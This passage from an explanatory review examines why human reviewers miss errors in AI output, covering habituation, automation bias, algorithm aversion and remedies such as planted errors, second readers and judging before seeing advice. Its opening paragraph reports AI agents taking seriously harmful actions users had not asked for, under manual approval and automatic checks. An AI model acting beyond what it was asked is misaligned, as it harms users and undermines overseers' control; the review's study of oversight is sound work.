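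Anthropic found a smaller advantage for the automatic check in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Another AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

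These weaknesses affect the comparison with the automatic check more than they affect the main finding about people. Unless the testers were unusually careless, a permission request that appears dozens of times a day stops few dangerous commands.

### Habituation or justified trust

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower decline over months of ordinary work. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews in public GitHub projects over about seven months of 2025.

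The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. The share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

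Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. As reviewers approved more, they commented less, and those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

This argument is weak, because the number of comments also depends on how many faults the code has. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line just as carefully as before would approve more of it and write fewer comments. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that better code would make the rise in approvals rational.

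The other checks also don't establish whether reviewers became more lenient toward the agents' code or the code improved. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this would also be expected if only the agents' code improved. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but a change of the same length can contain fewer bugs. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. However, each person's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate, and experienced users may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

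The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show whether reviewers read more or less carefully. More than half of the late reviews were still not approvals.

Reviewers can also come to trust a system for what seem to be good reasons and still be wrong. Suppose a physician has reviewed 50 drafts without noticing an error. If p is the share of drafts with an error, the chance of this happening is

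(1 − p × catch rate)⁵⁰

If more than about 6% of drafts were wrong, a physician who notices every error would have less than a 5% chance of reviewing 50 in a row without finding one. For that physician, a clean run of 50 is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 6%. But the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught only a third of the errors, and at that catch rate the same run is compatible with errors in up to 17% of drafts. If the physician then relaxes, the catch rate falls further and clean runs become more common, which seems to justify relaxing more.

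To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would have to measure errors directly. They could plant the same kinds of error early and late in a reviewer's experience, or count the bugs later found in approved code. If the code had improved and reviewers were still reading carefully, they would catch as large a share of the planted errors as before.

### Reduced scrutiny from the inside

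Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had chosen to check less. One described examining the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew this was unwise and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less. One said that finding a reference to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

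Several people who described their own inattention had still been approving steps, sending follow-up requests and asking the agent to fix things throughout, while paying attention only to whether the end result seemed to work. Such memories are unreliable, but these accounts suggest that a reviewer's activity is a poor measure of how closely they are checking the work.

The researchers then tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

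In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. Often these checks could not have exposed the defect, for example when someone reran the example supplied with the task. In five cases, a participant's own test revealed the defect but the participant didn't recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they recognised it.

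The order of the tasks hints at how quickly people relax. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it isn't evidence that one success is enough to undo the effect of a warning.

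Scrutiny also improved during the experiment. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They checked about as often but recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of this. Participants also saw how their first three solutions performed before they started the last three, and some said this made them check more thoroughly.

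## When reviewers trust the machine over their own judgement

A physician can read every line of a draft, doubt that ibuprofen suits this patient, and still send the reply because the system is usually right. Closer attention would not have prevented this error, because the physician's doubt was correct and they deferred to the system anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking or judgement, so studies of it often mix reviewers who never checked the output with reviewers who checked it and then deferred to the machine.

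### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

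After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. The researchers called this complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. The complacent participants had evidently turned their attention to their other tasks, steering and fuel management. A physician who reviews drafts between phone calls and appointments has similarly divided attention.

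*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not overcome it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine raises no alarm, and to follow its recommendations when they are wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

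Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention is central to both. Someone can have the right information on the screen without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people opened information that was enough to show the advice was wrong, then followed it anyway, an effect known as looking-but-not-seeing. A physician who opens the medication list and still sends the ibuprofen may have failed to register the blood thinner, or may have registered it and trusted the draft anyway. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before the machine's answer appeared.

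### Giving up a correct answer

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recorded those first thoughts in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system, and could replay the recordings as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

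In fact, the researchers had scripted the system's recommendations to get worse. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half heard the sound first, classified it and recorded their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

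Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants ended up agreeing with the system 42% of the time.

Some participants would have misjudged those sounds unaided, so agreement alone doesn't show deference. The group that judged first, however, did defer to the machine. Their first classifications were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but after they saw the recommendations, their accuracy in the last block was only 52%, below their unaided level. There were only two possible answers and the machine was always wrong, so anyone who switched to agree with it gave up a correct answer. These participants had listened and judged correctly, so inattention can't explain the loss.

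Participants' confidence in their first classifications fell over the four blocks, even though the classifications did not get worse. The drop in confidence was significant by the third block, while trust in the system did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed.

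The researchers had expected that judging first would protect people. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a problem through before they see an answer. But in the last block, the group that judged first did worse than the group that saw the recommendation first (52% against 65%). The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the last block alone is weaker evidence. With 24 people per group and scores that varied this much, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment doesn't support judging first, but it is too small to show that judging first does harm.

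The study's design limits how well its results apply to clinics. The participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, and nearly half had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations. The mismatch is unlikely to explain why participants abandoned their answers, though, because they had made their first classifications from the same mismatched recordings. A real system would rarely fail this quickly or completely, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

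### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

Physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment could not avoid the recommendation, but those in a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, could choose whether to consult the machine. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional resources and diagnostic suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group could see error-free suggestions. For the other, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

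Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's suggestions contained errors in only half the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the gap in correct diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 points.

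The gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, so automation bias can't account for all of it. On the three altered cases, one group had a correct suggestion and the other did not, so a physician who ignored ChatGPT completely would probably also have scored below one who received the right answer. The trial had no group that worked without AI to help separate the two effects. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not close the gap.

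The same caution applies to an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

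| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the machine's suggestion was correct, and the experienced radiologists did better only when it was wrong. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their routine results would not see that difference. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms.

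### Identical wrong grades with different labels

None of these experiments compared a machine's advice with the same advice from a person, so some of the deference might be to any suggestion, whatever its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list marking each of its five answers correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A label attributed the grade to a colleague for some teachers and to an AI grader for others. The teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

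The suggested grade was always wrong by three points. It was too harsh when four of the five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient when only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average remaining error, "colleague" | Average remaining error, "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
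| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label increased the remaining error in harsh grades by 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, and by 0.20 points (14%) without adjustment. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

If people generally deferred to machines, the AI label should have increased the remaining error for both harsh and lenient grades. The estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh grades (95% CI −0.63 to 0.41), but a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two. People were evidently influenced by what the machine recommended as well as by the fact that a machine recommended it.

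Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so they may have chosen their ratings partly to justify what they had just done. The paper also reports that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both cases, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred because the AI seemed more competent. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

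Most of the error had little to do with AI. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh grade ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, and the AI label added only 0.3. With lenient grades, they were off by almost two of the three points whichever label they saw. People tend to stay near a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring would also affect a physician checking a colleague's draft. The checklist made the fair grade easy to work out. In ordinary marking, where that is harder, teachers might rely more on the suggestion or more on their own judgement.

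### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct recommendations. In the first block of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the system was right 90% of the time, but participants' final decisions were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better on average by always agreeing with it. Even if every participant accepted the system's single mistake, they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations to score that low.

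Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first practised on 15 students and learned how each had done. Some watched the model predict 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

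In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even in one where the alternative was another person. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model beat the human, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The human predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90–97% more in a second task about airline passengers.

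The confidence ratings may explain why. In all four experiments, people had less confidence in the model after watching it make mistakes. Their confidence in a person fell after watching that person make mistakes in only one experiment, even though the person's mistakes were larger. People who were equally confident in both usually chose the person.

Aversion can also lead physicians to waste good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. This shows that physicians can gain almost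 nothing from access to a more accurate adviser. The result doesn't measure aversion directly, because some physicians with access may have rejected the model's correct diagnoses, while others may have asked it poor questions or hardly used it.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among specialists in a field. This can be consistent with Dratsch's mammogram results, because a radiologist who generally discounts the machine will reject more of its wrong suggestions and also more of its right ones.

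### What decides between the two

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile the conflicting findings with a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT Sloan says involved over 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation), though this varied with the field and the kind of AI.

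By this account, people should be averse to AI replies to patients' messages, since a good reply depends on the individual patient. Yet the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of the errors in AI drafts. Both meta-analyses mostly concern which adviser people prefer or how they respond to AI as consumers. A reviewer can dislike a system and still let its errors through, as the Greek teachers did.

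Whether reviewers learn the true results is probably a better guide to what they will do. People who watched Dietvorst's model in the practice round learned the true result after each prediction, so they saw every mistake it made in that round. Schlicker's participants classified a series of sounds without learning which answers were right, and most never realised that the machine was failing. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it holds, plausible errors do more damage than you would expect from their number, because users don't notice them and keep trusting the system. Obvious mistakes reduce that trust, perhaps too much.

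Control also affects whether people use an algorithm. Dietvorst's participants had to let the algorithm make all ten predictions or none. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A physician can edit any draft before sending it, so human review as usually arranged removes one of the main reasons for rejecting a machine.

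The more accurate a system is, the more often reviewers are right to defer to it. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians are even less likely to notice when it fails.

### When deferring is the better policy

People often defer to machines less than they should. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than people. Whether a reviewer should defer to a machine depends on how often each is right when they disagree.

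Suppose a physician classifies a share h of heart sounds correctly unaided, the machine classifies a share m correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements in which the machine is right is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

For a physician who is right 75% of the time, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 sounds | Machine is right in |
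| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% (as advertised) | 27 | 89% of them |
| 90% | 30 | 75% |
| 60% | 45 | 33% |
| 50% | 50 | 25% |
| 0% | 75 | 0% |

A physician who believed the advertised figure would be right to defer to the machine in nearly every disagreement. Schlicker's participants may therefore have reasoned sensibly from a figure that was no longer true.

They did have a clue, though, in how often they disagreed with the machine. At the advertised accuracy, this physician would expect to disagree on about three of ten sounds, but would disagree on seven or eight in the last block. If the machine were still 96% accurate, that many disagreements would mean the physician was right only 23% of the time, much worse than guessing. A reviewer who counts disagreements can therefore notice a severe failure without feedback. A mild failure is much harder to notice this way, because a fall in the machine's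 accuracy from 96% to 90% adds only three disagreements per 100 sounds.

The physician is also surer of some answers than of others. If q is the probability that the physician's own answer to this particular case is right, then once the machine disagrees, the odds that the physician is right are

q/(1 − q) × (1 − m)/m

These odds favour the physician only when q is greater than m. A physician who is 80% sure and disagrees with a machine that is right in 96% of similar cases has only a 14% chance of being right. If the physician then opens the chart, finds the blood thinner and becomes 99.5% sure, that chance rises to 89%.

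A 14% chance still doesn't justify sending the ibuprofen. The physician can look at the chart before choosing between the two answers. That takes a minute, and a bleed could kill the patient. Deferring makes most sense when further checking is impossible or would cost more than the error, as it might for someone predicting a product's sales.

The rule also depends on m being right for the case at hand. A system that is 96% accurate overall may be much less accurate for patients on unusual drugs, or after a software update. Individual physicians see too few cases, and learn too few of the outcomes, to detect this. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, because they can track a system's behaviour across many patients and detect a malfunction that no single reviewer would notice.

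## Changing how people review

Each reason reviewers miss errors suggests a remedy. If they relax because errors are rare, an employer can deliberately add some. If they defer to the machine, the employer can hide its answer until they have given their own. Some remedies raise reviewers' sensitivity (d′), while others only lower their criterion (c), which leads them to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

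### Planting errors among the drafts

When a clinic plants known errors, it raises the error rate its reviewers see. Because it knows where those errors are, it can also tell reviewers straight away when they miss one.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an early test that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback on their answers. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a weapon and participants got feedback. With the bursts, the miss rate for rare weapons was no higher than for frequent ones. But participants raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. In later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who read cervical smears, bursts also raised sensitivity. The effect of a burst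 fades within a few dozen images.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers mixed in 50 more displays, each with a T that they circled in red after the student answered, which raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts that were not planted, and a single burst of planted targets halfway through worked about as well. In two later experiments with two kinds of target, planting raised the catch rate for targets that were not planted from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%. False alarms did not increase.

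Becker and colleagues take this as a sign of better sensitivity, but students hardly ever mistook an L for a T, so a looser criterion would have produced few false alarms anyway. Their eye-tracking results are stronger evidence. With planted targets, the share of targets that students missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Students looked at no more items per display, so they had evidently learned where to look.

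The method is also limited because planting targets mostly helps people find the kind of target planted. When students searched for either a T or an O and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Wolfe and colleagues similarly found in 2007 that putting a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Without feedback, students improved only at finding the letter that the researchers planted often, but with feedback they also got somewhat better at finding the other letter.

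Chen and Howe asked whether staff time is better spent on planted targets than on a second reader. At Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree. In Chen and Howe's alternative, only one person read each image at first. Readers spent the time saved on images with planted targets and received feedback on them, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The readers were students who knew about the planted targets, as radiologists would have to.

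When the target was a faint T on a noisy background, planting led readers to catch more targets and probably to raise more false alarms, with weak evidence that sensitivity improved. When the target was a blurred disc that looked more like a tumour, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The experiments had only seven pairs of first readers and could have missed a modest gain, but they suggest that planting mainly lowers the criterion for reporting a target when right and wrong are hard to tell apart, as they are in AI drafts with plausible errors.

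A clinic may want reviewers to use a lower criterion. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, adding 100 drafts with planted errors raises the share of drafts with errors from 1% to 10%. If the earlier reviewer, who has d′ = 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, adjusts fully to the new share, their criterion falls from 3.3 to 2.1. They then catch four or five of the ten real errors instead of one, but raise about 18 false alarms instead of fewer than one and read 10% more drafts. Raising the share to 44% would take 768 planted errors.

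The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the system makes. Planting garbled doses would teach physicians to look for garbled doses, but the errors that get past the filters are more like ibuprofen in place of paracetamol. An artificial gun in an X-ray image harms nobody, but a planted drug error in a reply could harm a patient, so the clinic's software would have to block any reply in which the physician missed the planted error.

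Airports already use planting on a large scale. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates in airports that project artificial threats into X-ray images than in those that don't, though the airports that use the system may also differ in other ways, such as training. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging, which could help them stay attentive.

### Adding a second reader

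A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Panko's spreadsheet experiment suggested that people tend to miss the same errors, which limits the gain.

Studies of visual search differ on how much a second person helps. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites a laboratory experiment with mammograms in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than people working alone. But according to Chen and Howe, Wolfe and colleagues found that a pair missed as many rare targets as the better of its two members alone. If one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. These findings are compatible, since a pair that only matches its better member still beats the average person. But if a pair does no better than that, an employer who could identify the better reader in advance would gain nothing by adding the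 other.

False alarms depend on how the readers' verdicts are combined. If one flag is enough to hold back a draft, the pair catches every error that either reader notices, but a false alarm from either reader also holds back a draft. Victoria's third radiologist removes some of those false alarms but will sometimes overrule a correct catch. When both readers approve, nobody looks again, so errors that both find plausible go through.

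The second reader should work without seeing the first one's verdict. The Greek teachers who saw a colleague's wrong grade gave grades close to it, and a physician who sees that a colleague has approved a draft may likewise lean toward approving it. Independent double reading is expensive because the second person has to do the whole job again. An AI system could do the second reading for less money, but like a human reader, it would help only by catching errors the physician misses.

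Two reviewers may work better if each looks for different types of error. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different kind than when one person searched for all of them. In the clinic, a pharmacist could compare the drugs in each draft with the patient's medication list while a physician looks for missing questions and warnings. However, both might miss an error that neither was assigned to look for.

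### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known evidence for making people think before they see a machine's answer comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021). Online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements. It identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient correctly in 75% of meals and overlooked it in the rest.

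Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with the AI's confidence. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
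| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% that people reached without AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and showing the AI's suggestion immediately.

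If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the scored questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would prevent 9 or 10 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and cause about 48. It could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

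The 27% also pools all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports judging first. Schlicker and colleagues tested judging first on its own, with heart sounds, and it did not improve performance. The different kinds of error may explain the different results. Anyone who looked at the plate could see the ingredient that Buçinca's AI had overlooked, whereas a physician who doubts their own hearing has no such obvious evidence.

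The more recent *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) shows how people use advice after committing to an answer. In the study, 32 throat specialists across China categorised patients' conditions, then reviewed their answers with an AI system's assessment of the patient's voice. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. The share of precancerous or malignant lesions they caught rose from 54% to 75%, while their false alarm rate rose only from 9.4% to 11.9%, so d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.9.

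But their accuracy fell when the AI was wrong, and they were not clearly more likely to adopt its advice when it was right than when it was wrong. So the AI's knowledge helped them, but recording their own answer first did not make them good at spotting its mistakes. Everyone in the study answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the advice first.

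Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer takes time, and people don't like it. Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. Judging first adds more work for written drafts than for yes-or-no decisions, because a physician who has to decide on a painkiller, a dose and a follow-up before opening the draft has already done most of the work the draft was supposed to save. A clinic could limit the rule to one question per message, such as which drug is safe for this patient.

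### Making it cheap to object

In most review software, objecting takes more work than approving, because the reviewer has to fix the draft or explain what is wrong instead of clicking once. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work matters. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions values that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the values themselves.

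Each participant checked ten tables. Half had to correct any value they marked as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it. The researchers also varied whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus. They scored the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

People who had to supply corrections objected less often. They accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones, which is what a stricter criterion for objecting would produce. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss that the requirement lets more errors through.

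The remedy is to let reviewers flag a suspected error without having to fix it right away. A physician could press "hold" and pass the draft to a colleague, or write the correction later. Reviewers would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and somebody would still have to make the corrections. Separating the two steps would not help with errors that reviewers never notice, which seem to have been the larger problem in Beck and colleagues' experiment. People spent about as long on tables with a wrong value (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds).

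Reviewers caught 82% of values with a slip such as two confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% when finding the error required an understanding of the reporting rules. One correct value looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of reviewers accepted it. Changing a button won't teach reviewers the reporting rules or that distinction.

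People who began with three wrong values were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three right ones. This suggests that a short demonstration of a system's mistakes at the start of a shift may not help much, although participants in this study got no feedback confirming the mistakes.

### Paying and motivating reviewers

The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no consistent effect either. It was only £0.75, and nine in ten people could not win it, so many may have ignored it. It also rewarded accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it gave reviewers a reason to try harder but not to become more suspicious.

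Rewards have worked better in visual search when they favoured catching rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked people to look for three targets, one of which made up only 10% of target appearances. When the rare target earned the most points, the gap in speed and misses between rare and common targets was smaller than when all targets earned the same, but it did not close. The comparison was exploratory and was made between two experiments with different participants. Half of the displays contained a target, so participants did not go as long without something to find as a reviewer of good drafts does.

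They also describe an earlier experiment in which people lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm, which restored detection of rare targets. Two other studies of rewards found no such benefit. Penalizing misses more heavily changes the cost ratio in the formula for the best criterion, so we should expect more false alarms wherever right and wrong look alike. An employer could use this scheme only with planted errors, since nobody knows which natural errors a reviewer has missed.

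Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which participants got feedback on every item and cash for correct answers. Both reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it. At work, feedback on every item is rarely possible, for the same reason that rewards are hard to pay.

Kunar and colleagues used feedback instead of money to motivate people. Students with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which had a cancer added. The researchers falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These students then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change significantly. When the researchers also told people that their false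 alarm rate was too high, false alarms still rose and misses did not fall significantly.

Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a dull task with letters but not in a mammogram task. The most promising result came from a short passage saying that careful searching could help save lives. Students who read it missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral passage, with no detectable increase in false alarms. The passage is easy to use, but each group had only 20 people, and it may help physicians less because they already know why a bleed matters.

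A clinic that plants errors could give reviewers accurate feedback on their performance. This might be just as sobering as false feedback, which an employer could not keep giving.

### Choosing sceptical reviewers

A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. The more sceptical half caught more wrong values but also rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall.

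Part of this advantage comes from the task, in which four of the seven scored values were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. If only 1% of drafts contained an error, the same readiness to object would produce mostly false alarms. Sceptics would still catch more errors than enthusiasts, but they could be less accurate overall.

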